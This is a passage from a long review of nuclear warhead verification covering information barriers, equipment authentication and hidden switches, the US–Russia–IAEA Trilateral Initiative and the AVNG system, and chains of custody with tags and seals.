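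The host and the inspector disagree over custody of the equipment because each wants to be the last to inspect it privately before it is used. A host that handles it last could rig the pass/fail lights, and an inspector that handles it last could add a hidden transmitter. The inspector also cannot expect to take the machine home afterwards to check it for tampering, because by then it has processed secret data.

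New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, favored the host in its rules for inspection equipment. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could spend eight hours partly dismantling it in the inspectors' presence, and stored it between uses. The equipment was a simple neutron counter, used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated it by checking that it responded to a radioactive source. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues expect measurements on warheads to need much stricter checks, and describe authentication as an open problem.

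The main threat to the inspector is what Tolk calls a hidden switch, a feature that lets equipment pass ordinary performance tests but give altered results in use. The physicist Alexander Glaser says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can "design a machine that always gives you a green light".

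An inspector therefore has to look inside the equipment, and modern chips make this very hard. A processor from the early 1990s has millions of transistors and a current one has billions, too many for anyone to compare with a plan by eye, and manufacturers often do not publish the plan. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the barriers that laboratories had built. The six-attribute American system used five computers with 386 and 486 processors, and its successor ran Windows XP. Several other systems contained reprogrammable chips or commercial modules with unpublished software.

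A host could also hide a way to cheat in the software. Vavrek and colleagues describe malicious code that raises a detector's gamma-ray count by about a tenth during the hour of a scheduled inspection. The host could then present weapons with a tenth of their fissile material missing and build up a secret reserve. The code changes a shared software library and leaves the measurement program untouched, so an inspector who checked only the program's hash would find nothing wrong.

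### Tests, purchases and seals

The inspector can gain some confidence by watching the machine measure objects that are not secret. In open mode, the parties open the cabinet doors, attach screens and look at the full spectra. In secure mode, they shut the doors and see only the pass or fail lights. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues point out that the open tests are evidence about secure mode only if the instruments make the same measurement in both modes, so the analysers must receive no signal that differs between modes. But a hidden switch could work without such a signal, by using the computer's clock, or the radiation itself if the test samples differ noticeably from warheads.

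Test samples that resemble warheads would help, but they are hard to arrange because they would contain kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, belong to the host and stay in the host's building. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron think the inspector could come to trust such samples, with some effort, but find it difficult to see how anyone could put one in the machine without the host knowing which it was. A host who knew could set a hidden switch to make the machine show the expected result. The three also suggest a generator that feeds artificial pulses into the electronics, which would test everything except the detectors.

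Another approach is to prevent the other side from tampering with the parts. Tolk recommends "blind buys", in which a party buys ordinary commercial parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. The purchases should include the compiler (the program that turns readable source code into machine code) and, where possible, enough processors and memory chips for the whole life of the agreement, preferably from one production lot. This protects the buyer only until the parts reach the other party, and it gives the other party no reason to trust the buyer.

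Tamper-indicating enclosures, which show damage if someone opens them, are meant to protect the equipment after that. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), a report by an American government task force, recommends watching the seals with cameras, because a cheat would then have to defeat both at once. Vavrek and colleagues, however, assume that a host with a state's resources and private access to the equipment can defeat most seals, locks and passwords unnoticed.

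Their alternative is to test the whole machine for changes in its behavior. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it through a secret series of random settings, including abnormal ones, and records the spectrum it produces each time. When the machine comes back, the inspector repeats the series and checks whether the spectra differ by more than chance would explain. Because one of the settings is the system time, the series can trigger code set to run at the time of the inspection. The method detected two kinds of tampering in a laboratory system with a caesium source. It only works if the inspector repeats the series after the host has given up control of the machine. A host that insists on being the last to inspect the machine in private, and that keeps any machine that has measured a warhead, would never allow this.

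Publishing an information barrier's design lets anyone search it for weaknesses. Britain and Norway published the circuit plans and software of their joint barrier, and a Princeton group built a cheap one, IBX, that other researchers can copy. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes IBX as a basis for comparing approaches, not as a device for classified items. However, publication cannot show that the box in the inspection room matches the published plans.

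*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes that the host supply the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supply the firmware, the built-in software that runs on it. Each party also has its own unit for receiving the non-secret result. The inspector then has less reason to worry about rigged software, but the software still runs on the host's chips.

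### A processor simple enough to inspect

Kouzes and colleagues had suggested in 2001 that an older, simpler processor might be better than a powerful one full of unnecessary features. Kütt and Glaser took this idea much further by using the 6502, a 1970s processor with only 4,237 transistors. Others had photographed the chip at high resolution, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors.

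The chip's age is also an advantage, because its makers could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat a warhead inspection system designed forty years later. The processor is also so slow and limited that it would be very difficult to hide a useful switch in its software.

The prototype, IBX II, is an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s with two added circuit cards and a sodium iodide detector. Its program, which takes up about 4,000 bytes, sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the totals with a template. Kütt and Glaser made the template from a cobalt-60 source, then measured the same source 150 times as the genuine item and another 150 times with a little caesium-137 added. The two groups' scores were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two or three minutes.

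The experiment shows that a very old processor is fast enough for template matching, but it did not involve a warhead or any attempt to rig the machine. The added cards contain a commercial power module and a converter chip that both parties would also have to trust. A chip labelled 6502 could be a modern imitation, so Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to check chips with X-ray microscopy. The prototype also stops after a fixed number of counts instead of a fixed time, so its running time would reveal the strength of the source, as Tolk warned.

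### Random selection

The parties can make several identical copies of a machine and choose among them at random, instead of proving that one particular machine is clean. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a version of this for its analogue information barrier. The inspector supplies n copies, the host destroys n − 2 of them by taking them apart, and the parties use the remaining two.

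Suppose the inspector has altered two copies. The host could leave any of n(n − 1)/2 pairs intact, and only one of these pairs consists of the two altered copies. The chance that both escape is therefore:

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten copies there are 45 possible pairs, so p is about 2.2%. With 20 copies, p falls to about 0.5%. Altering a third copy would guarantee discovery, because only two copies go unchecked.

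The formula assumes that cheating requires altering both surviving copies, perhaps because the parties compare the two copies' results. If altering one copy is enough, that copy escapes the check with probability 2/n, or 20% for ten copies. This figure matters more to a host worried about leaks, because a single leaking machine could reveal a design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* nevertheless uses the first formula.

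MacArthur, Hauck and Thron reverse the roles to protect the inspector against a rigged machine. The host certifies several copies of the machine, and the inspector picks one to use in the inspection and at least one more to take home and dismantle. The host can let the inspector take a machine home because that machine has never measured anything secret.

The protection depends heavily on how many copies the inspector takes home. If the host alters five of ten copies and the inspector takes home one, there is a 28% chance that the parties use an altered copy while the inspector examines a clean one. If the inspector takes home eight, the host does best by altering a single copy, which gives it a 10% chance of success.

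All these figures also hold only if nobody can predict or influence the choice and the examination never misses an alteration. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues add in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the copies must be identical at the start and stay identical, so the parties need reliable seals or constant watch over a machine that may be deep inside the host's territory. The inspector still has to examine complicated chips, but can now do so at home without a time limit.

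Random selection is also expensive, particularly for a large neutron counter. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues suggest building the counter from six small slabs so the inspector can select and remove individual slabs. They consider small size more important than simplicity here, because the inspector can study a small but complicated part at leisure.

### Measuring how much a barrier leaks

A negotiator choosing between two barriers would want to know which leaks less information and which gives the inspector more confidence. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020) complain in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* that the field has no standard measure for such comparisons, like miles per gallon for cars. Researchers measure error rates for individual instruments, but these do not show how much a better barrier adds to an inspector's overall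 confidence. Kouzes and colleagues expected that cost would rise faster than confidence and that confidence would never reach 100%.

Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, propose measuring leakage as the average amount of information, in bits, that the inspector gains about the secret from the pass/fail light. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Ideally, seeing the light would not change the inspector's beliefs about the secret at all. But whether an item is genuine depends on what it is made of, so a light that gives information about whether the item is genuine usually also gives information about what it is made of.

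The amount depends on what the inspector already believes, which the host cannot know. The measure therefore takes the worst case over all possible beliefs:

I* = max over f of Σ p(y) × D(p(x|y) ‖ f(x))

Here x is the secret, y is the light, and f is the inspector's belief before the measurement. The sum runs over the possible results, and D measures how far each result shifts that belief.

Reinhardt and colleagues tried the measure on an invented item that contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The host wants to hide which of the two second isotopes it contains, which is at most one bit of information. The barrier counts gamma rays in one energy band and shows "valid" if the count falls within an agreed range. With a wide range, this pass-or-fail result could leak nearly 0.8 bits.

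A leak like this is possible because the inspector may have other information. For example, an inspector might already know that the item is either genuine and contains cobalt or fake and contains yttrium. The inspector would then learn from the light both whether the item is genuine and which isotope it contains.

With a much narrower range, the leak nearly disappeared and the light still gave the inspector useful information. Reinhardt and colleagues thought this might be a reasonable design, but cautioned that the result depends on the detector, the items and the possible fakes. The count rates in their example also imply that the design would reject more than 40% of genuine items.

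### Luke's objection to generic barriers

In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010), who works at Livermore, dismisses calls for research into advanced information barriers as "ill-fated and a waste of resources". Luke argues that a barrier is necessary only if there is a clear way for a measurement to leak sensitive information and the leak would put the host at a disadvantage. Determining whether a barrier is necessary therefore requires a risk analysis of particular measurements under a particular agreement. The designers of AVNG, the Russian three-attribute system, could work together because the two sides had already agreed on the attributes and on the need for a barrier.

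The leakage example supports Luke's position, because the same kind of light leaked almost nothing or most of the secret depending on the agreed range. Bonin and colleagues, who favor general research, also accept that performance measures must fit a specific scenario.

But some of Luke's own evidence suggests that a design can carry over between agreements that protect the same secrets. The Russian barrier for AVNG turned out much like the American ones of the 1990s, which Luke says is because both protected the same information. The problem of hidden switches carries over even more easily, because an inspector has to be able to trust a processor whatever the thresholds are.

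Waiting for a treaty would also lose time. Luke reports that AVNG took much too long, partly because of budgets and politics, and that staff turnover caused further delays. Bonin and colleagues mention a more encouraging precedent, in which an international group of scientists began designing a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban in 1976, two decades before the treaty opened for signature. Luke supports some early work too, and thinks each country should do much more on its own before the next joint design. The objection to starting early applies best to fixing thresholds and displays before anyone knows what an agreement will cover, and is much weaker against research on how to make processors that both sides can check.

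## The Trilateral Initiative: attribute checks by an international agency

The AVNG system that Luke discusses came out of the Trilateral Initiative. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed a way for the agency to monitor plutonium from nuclear weapons while its form was still secret. The IAEA's usual work, called safeguards, is checking that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make them. Its inspectors normally measure and sample the material themselves, but neither Russia nor the United States could allow this with a warhead component.

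In 1993 the United States placed a small amount of its weapon material, two tons of plutonium and ten tons of highly enriched uranium, under IAEA safeguards. But Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative from beginning to end, points out in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the United States could withdraw this material at will. The material was also in unclassified forms, whereas much of the plutonium that the United States and Russia had declared surplus was still in weapon components, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*. In 1996 senior Russian officials told Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, that Russia might be interested in joint work on disarmament. Blix suggested a three-way project, and the American and Russian ministers agreed to it that September.

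### What the agency would check

The parties considered four possible aims. The least ambitious was to accept only unclassified material, which needed no new system. The most ambitious was to follow warheads from when they came off their missiles. The parties chose an intermediate aim, under which the agency would accept secret items without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads. Confirming that would have required templates that the agency could trust, and it would have raised much greater security concerns. The Initiative therefore never attempted warhead confirmation, although people often cite it as a model for verifying disarmament.

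The experts first looked for an instrument too crude to reveal secrets, so that inspectors could read it freely. They found none, so they chose attribute tests behind an information barrier. The barrier would show whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapon-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold set for each facility. They did no similar work on uranium.

They also had to decide how much cheating the agency needed to catch. Shea recalls an informal yardstick of 1%, the reasoning being that a state taking back about that share of the monitored material might be preparing a strategic change. The agency could therefore check a sample instead of every container. If 1% of the containers in a store are false, a random sample of n containers misses all of them with a probability of about 0.99ⁿ, which is 5% for 300 containers. The sample needed is almost the same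 for a store of 10,000 containers as for one of 50,000. The six-attribute machine at Los Alamos took roughly an hour per measurement, and at that rate 300 containers would take more than seven working weeks of eight-hour days.

### The Model Verification Agreement

Lawyers drafted the Model Verification Agreement as a common text for the separate agreements that the United States and Russia would each sign with the IAEA. Mayhew, in *Verification Is Possible*, traces it to the standard text for safeguards in states without nuclear weapons. Each country would decide what material to submit and when, but could not take it back. Monitoring would continue until the material was used up or too diluted to use in any nuclear activity. A country could export the material if the importing state placed it under safeguards.

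Sources disagree about how complete this text was. Shea writes that the two countries were on the brink of agreeing to it in November 2001, and *Global Fissile Material Report 2008* calls it essentially finished. Mayhew counts irreversibility among the unsettled questions, because the parties had not agreed when plutonium was beyond recovery. In parallel talks on disposing of surplus plutonium, Russian experts argued that if it was sealed in glass with radioactive waste, a state could too easily recover it. The Americans thought the radiation was a sufficient deterrent, especially as the United States had other plutonium in storage that would be easier to use. If this was the only open question, the text was nearly finished, but the question concerned permanence, which was the main thing the new agreement added to the old voluntary one.

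Nobody had settled who would pay for the inspections either. Mayhew reports an unofficial estimate of $10 million a year, and the parties never agreed on an official one.

### Mayak, Savannah River and the secret in the mixture

The experts planned to start at two storage sites. The Russian site was the new facility at Mayak, in the Urals. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Mayak Fissile Material Storage Facility* (1998) gives its planned capacity as 50,000 containers. The containers stand in vertical tubes in a thick concrete floor. The American site was the K-Area at the Savannah River Site, in the hall of a retired reactor. By 2002 the parties had essentially agreed on verification arrangements for both.

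Once a container had passed the attribute tests, inspectors would seal it and monitor the storage site. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes simple radiation probes that could show whether an item was still in its place. Leaving items in place matters because each move gives the host a chance to swap the item.

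Eventually each country would convert its plutonium into reactor fuel, which would no longer need to be secret. The agency would treat the conversion plant as a closed box. Inspectors would check the attributes of sealed containers at the entrance, monitor the perimeter, use ordinary safeguards methods to measure everything that came out, and look inside once a year.

The material coming out would still have revealed the isotopic composition of the weapon plutonium, so the host could mix in up to 12% of civilian plutonium. The inspectors would not learn the composition of this addition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weapon plutonium contains 6% plutonium-240 and the added plutonium contains 20%. The mixture then contains

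(6 + 0.12 × 20) / 1.12 = 7.5%

An inspector who measures 7.5% and knows that the added plutonium contains 20% can calculate the original 6%. An inspector who knows only that the added plutonium contains between 5% and 25% can only narrow the original to between 5.4% and 7.8%. The scheme would have worked only in a plant built to plans that both sides had agreed on, and the parties never discussed specific plans.

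### Why it stopped in 2002

In September 2002 the American energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, the Russian atomic energy minister, Alexander Rumyantsev, and the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, declared the work complete. They told the experts to promptly begin discussing further three-way cooperation, and planned to meet again a year later. Neither the discussions nor the meeting took place.

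The official explanation was that the initiative had succeeded. The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent inspections and concluded that each country could now negotiate with the agency, but it also recommended more work on equipment authentication. Mayhew describes how, if the IAEA supplied an instrument, the host might reject it, refuse to say why, and keep it. The experts had agreed to design, build and test the equipment jointly, but this did not settle how the agency could trust a machine inside a Russian or American weapons facility. At a seminar reported in VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), Shea still listed authentication among the unresolved issues.

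Shea blames politics for the Initiative's end. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament steps that the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had agreed in 2000, which included completing the Initiative, and Putin's government was less enthusiastic about it than Yeltsin's had been. The separate agreement on plutonium disposal, also from 2000, drew attention away from the Initiative. In a later conference abstract, *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2014) wrote that the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

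The change of presidents cannot be the whole explanation. Abraham and Rumyantsev were already in office when they committed their organisations to completing the agreement in September 2001 (IAEA, 2001), and they closed the project a year later.

*Global Fissile Material Report 2008* shares whole passages with Shea's article, so it is hardly independent, but it adds a more specific reason. The United States was willing to submit pits, but Russia decided to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first and put two in each container. The shape was then no longer secret, but Russia still classified the isotopic composition, so inspectors would have needed an information barrier anyway. The Americans felt that letting an international agency measure a pit was a much bigger concession than letting it measure a ball, and the two governments could not find an exchange that looked equal. Foreign donors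 had also failed to pledge the two billion dollars Russia wanted to dispose of its plutonium.

Mayhew calls the timing bad luck but also faults how the parties set up the project. It was a feasibility study, with no promised quantity of material. This may have helped it get funding, but it also made the project too easy to abandon, because both governments could truthfully say that the study had done its job even though no inspector had checked anything.

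### The AVNG at Sarov

Work on the measuring system continued without the agency. American laboratories had shown a first prototype in June 1999. According to White (2012), in *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*, nobody had certified or authenticated it. In both this prototype and the six-attribute machine of 2000, some faults appeared only in secure mode, where the machine gave no diagnostic information, and the engineers lost a lot of time looking for them. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, behind a one-way barrier to reassure the inspector that the host was not using it to tamper.

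VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, then built the AVNG (Attribute Verification with Neutrons and Gamma Rays) with American funding. Like the Los Alamos machine, it measures a sealed container with a neutron multiplicity counter and a germanium gamma detector. Its three lights show whether plutonium is present, whether its mass is above 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1.

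The whole system is in a shielded room, whereas the American designs used shielded boxes. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that the system also relies more on software to control access to information, so inspectors have more code to check.

In *AVNG Authentication Features* (2010), Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain how the designers tried to make both modes behave alike. A control computer reads the door switches and the sensors that recognise the type of container. Containers for unclassified material have grooves cut into them, and only these containers allow open mode, which shows the full results on an external screen. A separate measurement computer handles the measurements. It can send data to the control computer but can't receive any from it, so it gets no information about whether the item is classified.

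*AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Russians demonstrated the machine over three days in June 2009. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, where they followed the morning's work by telephone and watched the video in the afternoon. To check that the video was of that day's measurements, they handed over objects the hosts could not have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in the video. They also asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera, and at one point chose which plutonium source to measure next.

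| Day | Item | Mode | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 kg of plutonium, ratio 0.07 | Open | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Open | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Imitator with no plutonium | Open | No | – | – |
| 2 | 1 kg, ratio 0.07, again | Open | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Open, then secure | Yes | No | No |

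The lights were correct every time. The machine also shut down properly when the operators opened the electronics room in secure mode, opened the counter during a measurement, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power. When the observers asked for a calibration with an empty container, it failed, as it should.

These were fairly easy cases. The Russians had also made a source of 2 kilograms with a ratio of 0.10, exactly on both limits, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it during the demonstration. The operators tested the secure mode only once. They filled in the groove on an unclassified container, so that the machine would treat it as secret, and measured it again. The source was a good choice, because it would have exposed a machine rigged to show only green lights in secure mode. But the hosts knew which source was inside and that it was a test, so they could have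 used a hidden switch to keep the rigging off.

*Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* (Livke, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) specifies that the plutonium sources were plutonium dioxide. The only item that earned three green lights was thus a container of oxide, which had failed at Los Alamos in 2000 because the machine there tested for it. The AVNG accepted the oxide as designed, because the Initiative had decided not to check whether an item came from a warhead. The machine accepts any sufficiently large amount of weapon-grade plutonium.

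The 2-kilogram threshold was loose too, at least for Mayak. A container with two of the Russian balls holds about 4 kilograms of plutonium, so the host could remove nearly half of it and still pass. Since the weight of the balls was no secret, an agreement for Mayak could have set the threshold much closer to 4 kilograms.

### Designing a machine with the other side

Luke credits the narrowness of the task for much of what went right. It also helped to assume from the start that every attribute needed an information barrier, because the Russians then didn't have to analyze what each measurement might reveal, which they would have had to do without the Americans. The experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and wrote to each other freely, so they could settle design changes quickly. By the time of the demonstration, the American team knew every component.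 Luke thinks the experts needed even more contact.

Even while cooperating, the Americans insisted on joint measurements of known plutonium samples. Luke calls these less than ideal as authentication but says they provided some confidence.

The main failure was the delay, caused partly by budgets, politics and staff turnover. The experts had provisional requirements in 2001 but did not have a complete machine until 2009. American laboratories had gone from their first prototype to the six-attribute machine in about fourteen months, though they were working alone and for a demonstration. An agreement that had to wait eight years for its instrument could easily lose its political support.

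Russia certified the AVNG for use at the Sarov facility. The experts had originally designed it for IAEA inspectors, but the IAEA would have had to authenticate it separately and never did. Nobody has used it to check declared weapon material. Plutonium went into storage at Mayak without an AVNG check. By November 2008, seven months before the demonstration, the US nuclear security agency, NNSA (2008), was describing the store as holding material from dismantled weapons. Rockwood and Shea (2015), in *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that any nuclear-armed state could still take up the Initiative's legal and technical work and finish the details.

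## Where a trusted warhead comes from: provenance, tags and seals

The Trilateral Initiative did not try to confirm warheads, partly because the IAEA would have needed templates it could trust. Comparing items is not enough to establish that trust, because 51 pieces of the same surplus plutonium would all match each other. After a panel at Sandia reviewed a scheme for comparing warheads in 2014, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* that even if every item a host declared matched every other, they could all be equivalent to an empty container.

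The inspector's trust therefore has to come from the item's provenance, meaning where it has been and what the host used it for. Yan and Glaser describe the usual proposal, which is to pick the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles or the wider arsenal.

### Picking a warhead from a missile field

A missile on duty is a good source for a trusted warhead because the host relies on it to deter an attack, so it presumably carries a real one. But Marleau and colleagues note that the host could have installed a fake there in advance to deceive the inspector. One fake is enough if the host can predict which missile the inspector will choose, but the host needs fakes on many missiles if the inspector chooses at random and at short notice.

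Suppose a fraction f of a large force carries identical fakes, and the inspector picks k missiles at random. All the picks miss the fakes with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, and all of them hit fakes with probability fᵏ. Otherwise the inspector has a mixture, and comparing the warheads with each other exposes it, provided the measurement can tell a fake from a real one. For five picks, the chances are:

| Share of missiles with fakes | All five real | Mixture | All five fake |
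|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 41% | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 90% | Almost 0 | 41% | 59% |
| 99% | Almost 0 | 5% | 95% |

If 10% of the warheads are fake, the inspector will often notice nothing wrong. This does little harm to the template, because in those cases the five warheads are genuine and any of them can serve as the reference. The host can get a false reference accepted only if all five are fake. To have a 90% chance of that, it would need fakes on about 98% of its missiles.

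Sampling can't rule out the possibility that the host has put fakes on most or all of its missiles. If 99% of the missiles carry fakes, 20 picks would all be fake 82% of the time, and if every missile carries one, no number of picks helps. The inspector's belief that the warheads are real then depends on judging that no state would secretly remove the real ones from nearly its whole force, and leave itself without a working deterrent, to fool an inspector later.

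That argument is strong for an entire force on alert. It is weaker for a single type of missile, because each type of warhead needs its own reference, and a host with several types could disarm one type and rely on the others. It is weaker still for warheads in storage, which the host doesn't need to be able to fire immediately.

Glaser and Yan (2020), in *Minimally Intrusive Approaches to Nuclear Warhead Verification*, suggest that the parties might not need a radiation measurement if a host could demonstrate a warhead's provenance well enough. In practice, an inspector who picks a missile still has to know that the object brought to the measuring room is the same one that was removed from the missile.

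### From the missile to the disposal of the parts

A chain of custody is an unbroken record that nobody has swapped or altered an item since the last check. The reference warhead needs one for as long as the parties use it. Every warhead that the host promises to dismantle also needs one, and that chain can break at any stage.

| Stage | How custody can break |
|---|---|
| Removal from the missile and transport | The host swaps the warhead before inspectors seal its container, or on the road |
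| Storage before dismantlement | The host opens or exchanges the container between visits |
| Dismantlement | Inspectors can't watch, so the host keeps the warhead and brings out other parts |
| Storage of the parts | The host takes parts back for new weapons |
| Disposal | The host swaps the material on the way to another site |

Checking the parts left after dismantlement is not enough to show that a declared warhead was dismantled. Gerdes, Johnston and Doyle (2001) explain in *A Proposed Approach for Monitoring Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* that the parts could be surplus stock that was never in a weapon, or could come from warheads other than the declared ones. Confirming a warhead and confirming its dismantlement are therefore separate tasks. A template measurement shows what an item was when it was measured, and only custody connects that item with the parts that come out later.

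In 1999 Los Alamos demonstrated a monitoring system at a Nevada test facility and at Pantex. The inspectors sit outside the sensitive area and watch screens. Each container carries a seal, an electronic tag that transmits a serial number, and a small camera that points only at the tag and seal. When the container reaches a dismantlement bay, workers remove this equipment in front of other cameras. They then take the container into the bay, which has no cameras because any picture of the work could reveal the design. Containers that come out with declared parts get a new seal and tag before they move on.

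Inspectors search the bay before and after the work to make sure it holds no spare parts, and cameras monitor the entrance. Gerdes and colleagues add that inspectors may sometimes need to measure containers that supposedly hold only non-nuclear parts, since the host could otherwise remove the plutonium in one.

A second system guarded the storage bunkers. Workers covered each container with a blanket with magnets sewn into it at random, and a sensor registered any change in the magnetic field. As long as nothing moved, a computer in the bunker sent an "all OK" signal every second, encrypted with a key that the inspectors had loaded. A host that set off a sensor would have one second to reach the computer, find the key and start sending false signals. This protection fails if the host can fool the sensors.

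Gerdes and colleagues expected the host to supply all this equipment, for safety and to prevent spying, so the inspectors need ways to check it. They can choose among identical seals and take a spare home, as they can with measuring machines. To check that a video is live, they can ask a worker to make a particular gesture, as the American observers did at Sarov ten years later. They can also ask for a spot of spray paint on a wall, then visit soon afterwards to see whether the paint is fresh and has the same shape as in the video.

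The demonstrations showed that a working weapons plant could accommodate this kind of monitoring, but not that the monitoring would catch a determined cheat. Gerdes and colleagues had not settled how to monitor parts on their way to another site, and they judged existing tags and seals "far too easily spoofed".

### Tags, buddy tags and guarded gates

A tag gives an item an identity that the host should not be able to copy. Sandia's reflective particle tag is a patch of clear material containing tiny reflective flakes. The flakes lie at random angles, so the pattern of reflections is extremely hard to reproduce. A tag applied across a weld or joint also works as a seal, because opening the joint disturbs the pattern.

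Tags also make it easier to check a limit on the number of warheads. Without them, inspectors would have to count at every site at almost the same time, because the host could move warheads between sites ahead of them. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the host receives exactly one tag per permitted warhead, the limit becomes a ban on untagged warheads, so finding even one is evidence of a violation.

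A host may refuse to attach a foreign object to a warhead, and tags with serial numbers could reveal how the host moves its weapons. In the early 1990s Sandia proposed the "buddy tag", which the host keeps near the warhead instead of on it. When the inspectors announce a visit, the host switches on the site's tags, and a motion sensor in each tag shows whether anyone has moved it since. The inspectors then count the tags and warheads. A 2017 design was meant to report any move of more than a metre but none of less than 75 centimetres.

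Suppose a host has 1,000 tags but keeps 1,100 warheads at ten declared sites. If every site is short of tags, the first inspection will reveal the excess. If the host concentrates the shortage at one site, an inspection of a random site has a 10% chance of finding it, and ten such inspections have a 65% chance.

This works only if the host can't drive the extra warheads away before the inspectors arrive. Somebody has to watch the site's boundary and search what passes through its gates, which is called perimeter and portal monitoring. Inspectors used it for missiles under two earlier treaties, INF and START. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) criticises New START for dropping it, although that treaty kept serial-number tracking. Warheads are much smaller than missiles, so the searches would have to be more intrusive. DeLand and colleagues left this problem out of their project,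 but say that any tagging scheme depends on solving it.

Reviewers of the buddy tag repeatedly objected that a host could put mock-ups beside the tags and hide the real warheads elsewhere. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers or measuring a random sample of the warheads. Both would help, but they would bring back some of the intrusion the buddy tag was meant to avoid.

### How well seals work

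A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened a container, not to keep people out. The IAEA relies heavily on seals for civilian nuclear material and verified 27,900 of them in 2021. Inspectors had to cut off its traditional metal seal, in use since the 1960s, and take it back to headquarters to be checked. They can check a newer seal, which the agency presented in 2022, on the spot.

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos that tried to open or replace seals without leaving signs that an inspector would notice. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997), the team defeated all 94 seals it studied, in four minutes on average. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, reported the same result for a larger group of seals and found that advanced technology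 did not make them reliably harder to defeat. By 2006 the team had studied 244 seals. About 19% of these had a role in nuclear safeguards, according to Johnston's *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), so the problem is not limited to seals for shops and warehouses.

In *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001), Johnston wrote that better seals were possible but that designers had made few with disarmament in mind. Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, blame the weaknesses of existing seals on poor designs, vague procedures and inspectors with too little training, and think that time and money could fix all three. They also offer a checklist of 25 warning signs for "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but aren't, and find that 16 of them often apply to nuclear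 seals. The checklist is weaker evidence than the tests because Johnston and Warner accept that some of its signs, such as great enthusiasm among the developers, can also accompany effective security.

Johnston (2014) later took a harsher view, writing in a letter to Physics Today that current tags and seals could not withstand skilled hobbyists, let alone a nuclear-armed state. Pierce Corden and David Hafemeister, whose article had prompted the letter, replied that tags and seals can't stand alone in a verification system, that combining several signatures makes them stronger, and that they need more research. Their reply concedes much of the criticism. The 1997 Los Alamos announcement had made a similar point, that a defeated seal does not mean the whole security programme has failed.

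The IAEA also requires a seal to pass a vulnerability assessment before inspectors use it. Brockman, Johnston and colleagues (2010), in *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems*, describe bringing the assessors in while engineers are still designing the seal, when weaknesses are easier to fix. The agency developed an improved adhesive seal this way.

The Los Alamos tests are a fairly realistic model of a seal that sits unwatched between inspections. The host owns the building and may have weeks to defeat a seal that the testers defeated in minutes. Gerdes and colleagues, including Johnston, thought that continuous close-up video of the seals might improve security considerably, but nobody had tested this thoroughly.

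A more sensitive seal can also create false alarms. White, Parada and colleagues (2024), in *Puck Passive Loop Seal*, describe a Sandia prototype that turns black when air gets in. Five of 83 prototypes changed colour before testing began, although nobody had tampered with them. Others darkened slowly and after three or four months could look as if someone had opened them. Under a treaty, each such seal might lead to a false accusation against the host.

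### Warheads that nobody declared

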